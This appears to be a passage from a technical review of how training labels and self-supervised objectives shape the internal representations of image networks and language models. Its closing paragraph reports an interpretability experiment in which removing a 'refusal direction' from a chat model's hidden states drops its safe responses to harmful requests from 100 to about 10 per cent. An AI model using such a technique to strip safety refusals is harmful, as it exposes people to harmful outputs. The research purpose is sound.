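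The successful labels contain few bits per photograph, but deciding how to divide the photographs took a great deal of knowledge. The source networks used to make the labels had already been trained, CLIP on captions and AlexNet on the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that counting the bits in a label does not measure this knowledge, and they also tried two sets of labels that need no source network.

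One set of labels replaced each ImageNet category with one of its broader parent categories in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. Networks trained with ten or more of these broader classes fitted the human judgements better than the 1,000-class network did. Only the network with 57 classes, the finest WordNet version tested, also fitted higher visual cortex better.

For the other set, Mehta and Bonner sorted the ImageNet categories into eight classes by whether the things in them were natural or artificial, small or large, and indoors or outdoors. A language model proposed the answers and the researchers corrected them. Training on these classes matched 1,000-class training in higher visual cortex and beat it on the human judgements, though it did slightly worse than training on the eight classes from CLIP. These labels still depend on human knowledge about objects.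 The experiments show that a few well-chosen distinctions can produce a human-like geometry, but not how a learner without a teacher would find those distinctions.

Coarse training does more than remove detail from the representation that a 1,000-class network would learn. Mehta and Bonner tested this by rebuilding the hidden states of both kinds of network from only their largest principal components. If coarse training only removed detail, the two networks should score about the same when few components remain. Instead, the coarse network matched the fMRI data and the human judgements better from three components upwards, and the gap persisted as they restored more. The broad distinctions that matter to people are therefore not just the largest principal components of the 1,000-class network.

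### Broad and specific names

Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, used everyday categories and also measured how much detail the learned representations kept. Their photographs showed 30 kinds of object, such as dogs, bananas and vans, which belonged to ten broader groups, such as mammals, fruit and vehicles. Psychologists call the specific labels basic-level and the broad ones superordinate. They trained a small image network on labels from one level only, or from one level and then the other.

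They then froze each network and tried to read both levels from its last convolutional layer, the layer just before the output. They did this first by training a linear classifier, and then by assigning each new photograph to the category whose average representation was most similar. The last column gives the average correlation with fMRI recordings from three people.

| Training labels | Specific, linear classifier | Specific, nearest average | Broad, linear classifier | Broad, nearest average | fMRI correlation |
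|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific only | 87% | 80% | 90% | 85% | 0.496 |
| Broad only | 80% | 66% | 93% | 89% | 0.422 |
| Specific, then broad | 85% | 78% | 94% | 91% | 0.503 |
| Broad, then specific | 86% | 81% | 93% | 90% | 0.538 |

Training on broad labels alone lowered accuracy on the specific categories by 7 percentage points when a linear classifier predicted the category from the hidden states, and by 14 points when each photograph was assigned to the category with the nearest average hidden state. A linear classifier can give extra weight to a small difference, whereas the nearest-average method uses the distances between hidden states unchanged. Much of the information about specific categories was still in the hidden states, but it had less influence on which photographs lay close together.

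The fMRI result is only weak evidence against Mehta and Bonner. The network with only broad labels had the lowest correlation, but the difference between 0.422 and 0.496 was not statistically significant, and the scans covered only two photographs of each object category. Ahn and colleagues also compared ten classes with 30, while Mehta and Bonner compared eight with 1,000. Mehta and Bonner's WordNet labels are the closest to those of Ahn and colleagues, and sets of only ten or 20 WordNet labels did not surpass fine labels in higher visual cortex.

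The two studies agree better on human judgements. Ahn and colleagues collected 9,697 odd-one-out choices from 51 people, including choices among three objects from the same broad group. When the objects came from three different groups, the network trained on broad labels predicted 63 per cent of the choices and the one trained on specific labels predicted 59 per cent. When all three came from the same group, such as a lemon, an orange and a banana, the figures were 59 and 56 per cent, but the difference was not significant. Training on broad labels at least did not make the network's judgements within a group noticeably less like people's.

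Ahn and colleagues also grouped the categories arbitrarily, so that a flute, a lemon and a lion might share a label, and trained a network on these labels before the specific ones. It did surprisingly well, sometimes about as well as the network that had first learned real broad groups, both in resisting image distortions and in matching the brain data. So some of the benefit of starting with fewer labels doesn't come from what the labels mean.

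### Recovering ten classes from five labels

Neural collapse predicts that a trained network maps all photographs with the same label to one point, whatever they show. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes into five pairs with little regard to meaning: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, to predict only the five merged labels.

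The network's last layer collapsed by the usual measures. The photographs formed five tight clusters, whose centres approached the symmetric arrangement that the theory predicts. But each cluster contained two smaller ones. Dogs lay closer to other dogs than to airplanes, although the training labels did not distinguish the two. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes over the data.

To measure how much of the original classification survived, Yang and colleagues took the last-layer hidden states of the training photographs and projected each merged class onto a plane with t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together. They then used a clustering algorithm to split each projection into two groups, and trained a linear classifier on the original hidden states using the resulting ten groups as labels. On new photographs, the classifier identified the original ten classes with over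 93 per cent accuracy, close to that of the same architecture trained on all ten labels.

Yang and colleagues helped the procedure a little by specifying that each merged class contained two groups and by matching the groups to the original class names in whichever way gave the best score. t-SNE can also make a tiny gap look large, so the 93 per cent shows that the distinction was present and easy to find, but not that it took up much of the space.

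They also tried the opposite change, randomly splitting each of the ten classes in two to make 20 labels. Two photographs of cats could have different labels for no visible reason. Early in training, the hidden states moved towards ten clusters, one for each real class. Later, the arbitrary labels separated the halves of each class, but the halves remained closer to each other than to other classes.

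With five labels, too, the clusters for the ten original classes appeared before the merged clusters. Zhao and colleagues found a similar order in their artificial languages, but Yang and colleagues, who used photographs, found that the earlier clusters remained even after the longest training they tried.

### Why coarse labels sometimes erase detail

Under Hong and colleagues' theorem, a network trained on coarse labels barely learns the features of subclasses, yet Yang and colleagues recovered the subclasses almost perfectly. What the merged classes have in common explains much of this conflict.

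In the theorem, all dogs share a feature that is enough to classify them, such as ear shape, but airplanes and dogs share no such feature. To give both the label "airplane or dog", a network has to detect each separately, so it learns the distinction that the label leaves out. This probably also helps explain the results Ahn and colleagues got with arbitrary groups, because a network can't learn a class of flutes, lemons and lions without learning something about each.

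Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence with CIFAR-100, an image collection whose 100 classes form 20 natural groups of five. When a network was trained on the group labels, its hidden states mixed bicycles with motorcycles, though both lay apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed. When the researchers instead merged the 100 classes into random groups, the classes within each group separated much better. Coarse labels seem most likely to hide a distinction when the things they group already look alike.

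The results also depend on the network and how it is trained. Yang and colleagues found the smaller clusters in ResNet and in DenseNet, another image architecture, but not in VGG, an older one, and the clusters were clearer under some training settings than others. They prove that a small network can keep groups with a shared label apart, but the proof covers only simple artificial data and a limited period of training. Neither their theorem nor that of Hong and colleagues predicts how much detail an arbitrary network will lose.

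The layer examined and the training time also matter. Yang and colleagues examined the last hidden layer late in training, where neural collapse should appear. Mehta and Bonner trained for a fixed 20 passes and chose whichever layer best matched the biological data, which could be well before the output. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether coarse labels would collapse the last layer.

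Giving a network a human-like geometry is also a different goal from making it useful for fine distinctions. Moving all dogs close together makes it easier to predict that people will pick the van as the odd one out among two dogs and a van, but it does not help tell a poodle from a Labrador. Mehta and Bonner accept that recognizing finer categories requires further learning, and Hong and colleagues found that finer labels gave better accuracy on later tasks. Both findings can be true of the same network, because human-like geometry depends on which differences are large, while accuracy on later tasks depends on which differences a classifier can use.

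### Learning from human judgements

People can also learn different labels for the same things. In *Dynamic updating of hippocampal object representations reflects new conceptual knowledge*, Mack, Love and Preston (2016) studied what happens in the brain when a new goal makes different features relevant. They showed 23 volunteers eight pictures of insects that had the same body but covered every combination of two kinds of legs, antennae and mouth. Because the pictures stay the same, a change in how the brain groups them must come from what the person has learned to attend to.

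The hippocampus, a region important for memory, updated its organization of the insects to reflect the newly relevant features, according to a summary by the University of Texas at Austin. The summary attributes the shift in attention to the prefrontal cortex. The experiment resembles fine-tuning more than training from scratch, because the volunteers already had representations from a lifetime of visual experience that the task could rearrange.

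In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks directly on human-like similarity judgements. Of the experiments on images, this comes closest to training on human preferences, because an odd-one-out judgement, like a preference pair, records a person's choice but not the reasons for it.

The method needs a way to turn a network's representations into a choice. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured the similarity $S_{ab}$ of pictures $a$ and $b$ by multiplying their representations entry by entry and adding up the products. For three pictures $i$, $j$ and $k$, the probability that $i$ and $j$ form the most similar pair is

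$$P(i,j) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

If the similarities are 2, 0 and 0, the first pair has a probability of about 79 per cent, and the third picture is the likely odd one out. As with reward scores, only the differences matter, so adding the same amount to all three similarities does not change the probabilities.

Muttenthaler and colleagues used a large vision model as a teacher and fitted a single linear transformation of its representations to the same 4.7 million human judgements that Mehta and Bonner used for comparison. They estimated how uncertain people were about each choice, expressed this as probabilities, and trained the teacher to reproduce them. A penalty limited how much the transformation could change the similarities between close neighbours. The adjusted teacher then labelled ten million sets of three ImageNet photographs with its own probabilities.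 The researchers fine-tuned other vision models on these labels, so most of the labels those models learned from were a model's predictions of human judgements.

To test the result, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new human judgements at several levels of detail. On sets of broadly different objects, fine-tuning raised the models' agreement with the most common human choice from between 36 and 57 per cent to between 66 and 69 per cent, where guessing would give 33. People agreed with one another about 62 per cent of the time, which the models could exceed because they were predicting the majority choice. Agreement on fine distinctions within a category improved less, and most models reached about 60 per cent.

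Fine-tuning moved the representations of photographs of the same kind of object closer together, moved those from the same broad category somewhat closer, and moved those from different broad categories apart. In one classifier, lizards had been near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After fine-tuning, they were near other animals.

The models generally remained useful for specific tasks after these changes. The researchers tested four models on ten collections of images, including kinds of birds and flowers, by training a simple classifier on one labelled example per class. Accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 cases. A model can arrange broad categories in a more human-like way without losing fine ones, at least when training starts from a model that already represents both.

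The teacher provides some evidence on whether labels create categories or select existing ones. A linear transformation can stretch, shrink and rotate a representation, but it can't separate two photographs that the original network placed at the same point. Because a linear transformation was enough to bring the teacher close to the limit set by human disagreement, its representation must already have contained most of the distinctions people used. The human labels therefore selected existing distinctions by giving them more weight, although the teacher's earlier training may have created some of those distinctions.

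Muttenthaler and colleagues usually drew two photographs in each fine-tuning triplet from one cluster of the teacher's representations and the third from another, so the choice of examples already emphasized broad groups. The change in geometry therefore reflects both the labels and the selection of images, and the experiment isolates the effect of the labels less strictly than the experiments by Mehta and Bonner or Yang and colleagues.

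A preference between two written answers also constrains a model's hidden states much less than an odd-one-out judgment does. The odd-one-out loss is calculated from the similarities between representations, so training directly specifies which pictures' representations should move closer together. A preference label only specifies which output should become more likely, and a language model can often achieve that by changing how it uses its existing representations, while rearranging them much less.

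## Training with labels compared with training without them

Every network in the relabelling experiments learned some set of labels. Training a network on the same photographs without labels gives an idea of how much of the geometry of its representations comes from the photographs. The network still needs a target, which researchers take from the images. These experiments therefore compare two kinds of target, and the result depends on what the network must learn to meet the self-supervised target as well as on the absence of labels.

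### A network with one hidden unit

The simplest self-supervised network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. If its hidden layer is smaller than the input, it has to lose some information.

Suppose a collection contains four equally common photographs, each described by two numbers. The first is the brightness of the background, either 3 or −3, and the second is the shape of the animal's ears, 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Brightness has a variance of 9, ear shape has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. A linear network, which only multiplies and adds, represents each photograph by one number in its single hidden unit.

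If the hidden unit measures the input along a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the brightness axis, the best possible reconstruction has an average squared error of

$$E(\theta) = 10 - (9\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta) = 1 + 8\sin^2\theta.$$

The total variance is 10, and the bracketed term is the variance along the chosen direction. The error is lowest at $\theta = 0$, where the hidden unit encodes brightness and loses all information about ear shape.

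Now suppose the same network has to predict a label, 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". A hidden unit that records ear shape predicts every label correctly, but one that records brightness can do no better than predict 0 every time, because brightness is uncorrelated with the label.

| Photograph | Input | Autoencoder's hidden unit | Classifier's hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, bright background | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
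| dog, bright background | (3, −1) | 3 | −1 |
| cat, dark background | (−3, 1) | −3 | 1 |
| dog, dark background | (−3, −1) | −3 | −1 |

The autoencoder puts the two photographs with bright backgrounds at the same point, while the classifier puts the two cats at the same point. With a second hidden unit, the autoencoder could keep both features, but learning brightness still would not help the classifier predict the labels.

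Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analyze linear networks of any size. If $W_1$ contains the weights into the hidden layer and $W_2$ the weights out of it, gradual training changes $W_1$ at a rate proportional to

$$W_2^{\top}\left(\Sigma_{yx} - W_2 W_1 \Sigma_x\right).$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ contains the correlations among the inputs, and $\Sigma_{yx}$ contains those between the targets and the inputs. The targets affect learning only through $\Sigma_{yx}$. An autoencoder's target is its input, so $\Sigma_{yx}$ equals $\Sigma_x$. In the example, its entries are 9 for brightness and 1 for ear shape, while with the cat and dog labels they are 0 and 1. While the weights are tiny, each feature grows exponentially at a rate set by its entry, so even an autoencoder with room for both features learns brightness first.

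Saxe and colleagues solved the equations exactly for inputs that are almost uncorrelated, such as arbitrary codes for a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The targets were properties such as "can move" and "can fly". They split $\Sigma_{yx}$ into independent distinctions, each with a strength $s$, and showed that the time needed to learn a distinction is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon},$$

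where $\varepsilon$ is its tiny strength at the start. The distinction between animals and plants is the strongest, so the hidden layer separates them first and separates birds from fish later. At the end of training, distances along each distinction are proportional to $\sqrt{s}$, so the strongest one also takes up the most space. No target names "animal", but the canary and the salmon share the property "can move", much as contexts in a language model can share next words.

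The theory implies that training with and without labels should give similar results when the features that vary most among the photographs also predict the labels, because both objectives then favour the same features. However, a linear network can only select among features already in its input. A deep network has to compute ear shape from pixels, and the theory does not cover how it learns to do that.

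### Labels that barely reach the hidden layer

A network can learn its labels perfectly even if they have little effect on its hidden layer. In *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020) trained linear networks to link eight plants and animals to 15 properties. They combined ordinary error correction with Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together and doesn't use the targets. On its own, Hebbian learning finds the largest principal component of the inputs, as the autoencoder with one hidden unit does.

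The inputs were again arbitrary codes, so any similarity between the oak and the pine in the hidden layer had to come from the targets. Under ordinary gradient descent, the hidden layer reproduced the hierarchy of plants and animals. With strong Hebbian learning, the networks quickly reached zero training error, but the hidden layer lacked the hierarchy. Its input weights came mostly from Hebbian updates, so the output weights had to fit the properties.

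Cao and colleagues also varied how strongly the output layer fed back to the hidden layer during learning. Every network in this series learned the task perfectly, but the strength of the feedback changed whether broad distinctions, such as animal and plant, or narrow ones, such as oak and pine, dominated the hidden layer's geometry. The geometry affected how the networks generalized. After learning one new property of the oak, a network trained by gradient descent extended it to other items according to the hierarchy, but a network trained with strong feedback and a small amount of reversed Hebbian learning did not.

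Correct outputs are therefore weak evidence that labels have reorganized a network's representations. The experiment was deliberately unfavourable to Hebbian learning, because the inputs contained no hierarchy for it to find. Cao and colleagues note that Hebbian learning might recover a hierarchy from inputs that contain one, as photographs may.

### Contrastive networks

Most of the comparisons on real photographs use contrastive learning instead of autoencoders. SimCLR, a widely used method from 2020, makes two altered copies of each photograph by randomly cropping it, flipping it and distorting its colours. The network learns to give the two copies similar representations and to give copies of other photographs different ones. For a copy $i$ whose partner is $j$, the loss is

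$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between the two representations and the sum covers every other copy in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar copies. The loss has the same form as that of a classifier in which every photograph is its own class.

In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 either with SimCLR or with class labels, using three random starts for each method. They compared layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which, like RSA, compares tables of pairwise similarities. In a ResNet, as in a transformer, each block of layers adds its output to a running sum. After the first few blocks, what each block added differed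 considerably between the two training methods, but the running sums remained similar until the last few layers, where they diverged quickly.

Despite this divergence, the contrastive network still represented the classes. In both networks, a linear probe identified the ten classes more accurately at each successive layer. The geometry also came closer to the ideal arrangement of ten separate class points, though near the output this happened much faster in the network trained on labels. Learning to match altered copies of images therefore produced much of the class structure. It also made the last layers of the contrastive network much less sensitive to cropping and colour changes. Training on labels did not produce the same insensitivity, even though Grigg and colleagues tested that network with milder alterations.

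The training recipes also differed. The contrastive networks trained for 1,300 passes over the data and the labelled ones for 300, with different batch sizes and different alterations to the images. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the labels.

Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared contrastive training with and without labels, using the same initial weights, batches and altered images for both. Without labels, training pushes the representation of a cat photograph away from those of all other photographs, including other cats. Their supervised version uses the labels only to leave the other cats out of the sum in the loss. With 1,000 classes of equal size, this removes about one photograph in a thousand, but with ten classes it removes one in ten. The two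 kinds of training should therefore agree more closely when there are more classes.

Luthra and colleagues prove a bound on how much the two tables of similarities can differ, and the bound shrinks as the number of classes grows. But it also contains the factor $e^{2/\tau}$, which is about 7 at a temperature of 1 and about 485 million at a temperature of 0.1, so it guarantees very little at low temperatures, where the experiments are better evidence. On five image collections, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the similarity between the two networks' representations increased with the number of classes and with the temperature. The networks' weights could move in very different directions during training while their representations stayed close.

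Luthra and colleagues' supervised objective never pulls different members of a class together. Ordinary classification and a contrastive loss that does pull them together gave representations less like those of the network trained without labels than Luthra and colleagues' objective did. Some of the late divergence that Grigg and colleagues found may therefore come from that pull, which also drives neural collapse, rather than simply from the presence of labels.

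Another way to compare training objectives is by how the variance of the representations is spread over their principal components. Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, found that the variance of the $n$th component falls roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$ in the intermediate layers of many image networks, including some trained with labels and others trained with three self-supervised methods. Networks with $\alpha$ close to 1 tended to perform better on later tasks. But two networks with the same $\alpha$ could still group their inputs differently, because $\alpha$ does not depend on what each component represents.

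### Detectors and shared errors

Earlier comparisons used fully trained networks, and some of the self-supervised methods they tested are now dated. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) examined 12 networks, nearly all versions of AlexNet, from before contrastive learning became common. These networks had learned tasks such as rearranging a scrambled image, colouring a grey photograph or predicting the sound that accompanies a video frame.

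The method identifies individual hidden units that respond to a nameable concept. It compares the image regions where a unit is most active (the top 0.5 per cent of its responses) with regions that people have marked as, for example, "dog" or "striped". If the overlap exceeds 4 per cent of the combined area, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

Training on labelled scenes produced the largest number of distinct detectors. The self-supervised networks had many detectors for textures but relatively few for objects. Their detectors also reflected their tasks. The network that coloured grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input had no colour, and the one that predicted sounds had some for people and cars.

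These detector counts don't measure the geometry of a representation. When Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the last convolutional layer of a network trained on scenes, the number of distinct detectors fell by 80 per cent, although a rotation leaves every distance and angle unchanged. In a similar test, a network could classify scenes just as well from a rotated layer once its later layers had been retrained. A self-supervised network with few object detectors might therefore represent objects along directions that combine many units. But the early self-supervised networks also performed worse when the researchers used their representations to classify new image collections, so rotation probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

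By 2020, contrastive networks, which are trained without labels, were nearly as accurate as networks trained with them. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, compared eight contrastive networks with 24 trained on ImageNet labels, using more than 130,000 human responses to distorted or unusual images. They measured whether two networks, or a network and a person, made mistakes on the same images more often than chance would predict, with 0 meaning chance. People scored 0.32 with one another on average. Contrastive networks and those trained with labels shared mistakes with each other about as much as networks of the same kind did, and much more than either kind did with people.

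The two kinds of network also tended to classify images the same way when shape and texture conflicted. Given a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, most classified it by texture, whereas people strongly favour shape. SimCLR networks relied less on texture, classifying by it about 60 per cent of the time, and were much more accurate on images with some kinds of noise. Geirhos and colleagues could not tell whether this came from SimCLR's objective or from the particular ways it alters training images.

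Shared errors are only indirect evidence about hidden states. The contrastive networks needed a final linear classifier, trained on ImageNet labels, to produce answers. The results therefore show that similar mistakes arise when labels train only this classifier, but some of the agreement could come from the classifier itself.

### Categories that no label named

In *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*, Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025) tested whether networks group images from categories they weren't trained on. They trained ResNet-18 on 50 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, once without labels, using SimCLR, and once with category labels, applying the same image alterations both times. They then froze the networks and tested them on the other 50 categories, which came from entirely different broad groups.

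For each pair of new categories, the researchers averaged the representations of ten example images from each and assigned each further image to the category with the nearer average. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The contrastive network reached about 89 per cent in a fairly early layer and 86 per cent in a late one. The labelled network reached about 90 per cent in the late layer. The two were about equally accurate at their best layers, but the contrastive network was already accurate in layers where the labelled one was not.

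Kataoka and colleagues then grouped the categories into ten clusters, treating two categories as close if a network often confused them. In both networks, the clusters largely matched the broad groups that people had defined for the collection. The contrastive network had a clear cluster for reptiles, which the network trained with labels lacked. SimSiam, another method that matches altered copies, gave broadly similar results with lower accuracy.

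The networks' confusions also resembled those of people. On the ten CIFAR-10 categories, the rank correlation between the contrastive network's confusions and those of 2,750 people was between about 0.8 and 0.9 at every layer. Geirhos and colleagues found that contrastive networks make errors unlike people's, but the two studies measured different things. Kataoka and colleagues used ordinary photographs and averaged over all images of a category, so a network and a person could both confuse cats with dogs without misclassifying the same images. Geirhos and colleagues looked at errors on individual images, and their test of confusions between categories used noisy images, for which the networks increasingly gave the same answer every time.

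These results suggest that categories can form without labels, at least for broad groups of objects. Labels may still influence categories they don't name, and *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* found a case where this appeared to happen.

Researchers took a ResNet-18 trained on the ImageNet object labels, froze it, and replaced its output layer. They trained the new layer to classify coloured words, using only a few narrow bands of hue, then tested hues between the bands to see where the answer changed from one colour to the next. When they moved the training bands, these borders mostly stayed where they were, dividing the spectrum into about seven regions. The borders should have moved with the bands if the network represented hue as a smooth continuum. Ten people who did a similar matching task had borders in much the same places.

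As a control, the researchers trained the same architecture on the same photographs to distinguish natural scenes from artificial ones. This network did not divide the spectrum into human-like colours. The photographs alone therefore cannot account for the categories, although further analysis in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* suggests that the distribution of colours in ImageNet partly explains where the borders fall. Because the control also reduced the number of classes from 1,000 to two, it does not show whether colour categories depend on learning about objects in particular or would appear under any labels fine enough to make colour useful.

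### What changes along with the objective

Only some of these experiments come close to changing the objective alone. Luthra and colleagues matched the most conditions, but their supervised objective was a small modification of the contrastive one. Kataoka and colleagues matched the architecture, photographs and alterations. The other comparisons often also differed in training recipe, architecture or photographs. Both 2025 studies relied mainly on SimCLR, so their results may not extend to newer self-supervised models.

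Contrastive training still involves a human decision about which images count as the same. In the example with four photographs, brightness varied most, so an autoencoder with one hidden unit kept it. Suppose a contrastive network is trained to match two copies of each photograph, with the brightness of each copy changed at random. Brightness can no longer help it match the copies, but ear shape can, so the network is likely to keep ear shape, as the classifier did. If the alterations cropped out the ears and left brightness alone, the network would be likely to keep brightness instead. The choice of alterations therefore determines whether the network separates cats from dogs, even though neither version uses those labels.

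Labelled and unlabelled training differ less than their names suggest. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) treats self-supervised learning as an approximation of supervised learning that constructs its own supervision signal. Even methods that do not compare a photograph with other photographs still train a network to match different views of the same input, as the survey *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) explains.

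The choice of photographs in a dataset can provide some of the same information as labels. ImageNet mostly shows individual objects, so when a contrastive network learns to match two crops of one photograph, both often show parts of the same animal or tool. In a street scene, one crop might show a bicycle and the other a shop window, and matching them would encourage the network to represent the kind of place. A contrastive network trained on ImageNet therefore benefits from people's decisions about what to photograph and collect, even if it never receives their labels.

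## Supervised fine-tuning of language models with different targets

Most of the image experiments trained networks from random weights, but a language model already represents many distinctions when fine-tuning begins.

### Class labels and BERT

Early evidence comes from BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018 and pretrained mainly to fill in hidden words. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a 12-layer BERT on three kinds of label. The labels in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, record whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The labels in SQuAD, a reading test, mark where the answer to a question begins and ends in a passage. Dependency parsing labels link each word to the word it depends on grammatically.

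The researchers used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare each layer of BERT before and after fine-tuning, on words from Wikipedia sentences. The MNLI labels changed BERT least, and even the second-to-last layer kept a similarity of 0.84 with the original. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then diverged quickly. Parsing labels changed the model from layer 4 or 5 upwards. The researchers also froze the lower layers during training to see which ones had to change. MNLI accuracy fell noticeably only when they froze the last two layers as well, while parsing performance fell with far fewer layers frozen.

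Fine-tuning erased little of what BERT had learned. Merchant and colleagues trained probes for eight grammatical and semantic properties, and fine-tuning changed a probe's score by less than 3 points in all but one case. The exception was a gain of about 4 points in identifying phrases after training on parsing labels, which require similar knowledge. For comparison, a BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points lower than the original.

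*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) measures the gaps between classes, because probes alone can't show whether fine-tuning rearranged them. Its method divides the hidden states into non-overlapping clusters that each contain a single label. In a tiny two-layer BERT, words labelled by part of speech formed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards. But the accuracy of a small neural network trained as a probe to identify the part of speech rose only from 90.8 to 91.7 per cent. Fine-tuning had mostly grouped examples of categories that the probe could already distinguish. The strongest evidence that it made new distinctions readable comes from a task with 50 types of question, where the probe's accuracy in the tiny model rose from 68 to 84 per cent.

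In the 12-layer BERT, each class in the other four tasks already formed a single cluster before fine-tuning. A linear classifier could have separated the classes without any change to the hidden states, but fine-tuning pushed them further apart. It also kept much of their original arrangement. Even in the upper layers, distances between classes after fine-tuning correlated with the original distances at above 0.5.

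Zhou and Srikumar then tested how fine-tuning on one set of labels affects the classes of another. They labelled prepositions by role and by function. In "she works at a bank", the role of "at" is to mark membership of an organization, and its function is to express location. The table shows how fine-tuning on different labels changed the distance between each of the 40 function classes and its nearest neighbour.

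| Labels used in fine-tuning | Gaps that widened | Gaps that narrowed | Average change | Probe accuracy on function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 87.8% |
| Function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.6% |
| Role | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.5% |
| Part of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.2% |

Part-of-speech labels put all prepositions in one class, and training on them narrowed every gap between the prepositions' functions. Collapse theory predicts a tendency toward such narrowing, but the probe still recovered most of the functions. The part-of-speech labels came from a different collection of sentences, so the last row does not completely isolate the effect of the labels.

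### Labels for similar sentences

Sentence embeddings represent a whole sentence as one vector. They allow a more direct test of label choice because the loss depends on the similarities between vectors, as in the odd-one-out training of Muttenthaler and colleagues. In *SimCSE*, Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) fine-tuned BERT with almost the same contrastive loss as SimCLR and varied which sentences counted as partners.

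The version without labels pairs each sentence with itself. The model processes the sentence twice, each time with a different random tenth of certain internal values switched off, and learns to match the two resulting vectors. The labelled version pairs each sentence with others that annotators wrote in response to it. For "A man is playing a guitar on stage", they might write "A musician is performing", which must be true, "The man is famous", which might be true, and "The man is asleep", which must be false. Training moves the original sentence's vector closer to the vector of the sentence that must be true and further from the vector of the one that must be false.

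Gao and colleagues scored each model by the rank correlation between its sentence similarities and human ratings, with 100 as the maximum. The model trained without labels scored 82.5 on their development data. They then trained models on 134,000 annotated pairs of each of three kinds. Training a model to place each sentence near one it implies gave 84.1, near one that might be true gave 82.6, and near one that contradicts it gave 77.5. Using the full set of implied sentences gave 84.9, and also pushing contradictions away raised the score to 86.2. A contradiction often describes the same people and setting as the original sentence, so a model needs a training signal to separate the two. Without labels, the loss treats a contradiction like any other sentence in the batch.

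However, much of the improvement over BERT did not require these labels. Averaged over seven test collections, BERT's vectors scored 56.7, the version trained without labels 76.3, and the version trained with them 81.6. BERT's vectors occupy a narrow cone, and contrastive training spread them out while largely keeping neighbouring sentences close together. An earlier model, SBERT, learned from the same kind of annotations through three-way classification and scored only 74.9, so how the loss uses labels can matter as much as what the labels record.

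### Old features in new contexts

Modern supervised fine-tuning uses whole answers as targets, and two recent studies show that no single measure captures how much this changes a model's representations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that hidden states pointed in very similar directions before and after fine-tuning, but the sparse-autoencoder features active in them differed much more. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found that when a model learned unfamiliar facts, its representations of people, places and other entities outside the training set shifted relative to one another rather than moving together. Zhou and Srikumar's finding that fine-tuning mostly preserves the layout of classes may therefore not extend to every kind of target.

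Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, asked whether chat models need new features or use the base model's features differently. They compared six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with their chat versions. They trained sparse autoencoders for each base model, with 65,536 features of which 100 could be active at once, then used them to reconstruct the chat model's hidden states.

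The dictionaries still worked fairly well. Unexplained variance rose by about 5 per cent when the text changed from ordinary documents to chats, and by another 2 to 3 per cent when the researchers replaced the base model with the chat model. This might have been because the hidden states had hardly changed, so Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens for which the two models' hidden states had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13 to 17 per cent of tokens depending on the layer. For these tokens, the base dictionary's reconstruction error was only 30 to 70 per cent of the difference between the two models' hidden states. The dictionary could describe both models, but with different features, since those active in both made up only 10 to 50 per cent of those active in either.

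They tested whether this mattered for behaviour by studying how Gemma-2-2B refuses harmful requests. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the chat model's average hidden state for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones. They then rebuilt this direction from the 64 base-dictionary features that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the chat model. The copy was rough, with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the original, but deleting it from the chat model's hidden states reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 to about 10 per cent. Adding it to harmless requests caused refusals about half the time. When they chose the 64 features by their activity in the base model, the same interventions had much less effect. Only five features appeared in both sets.

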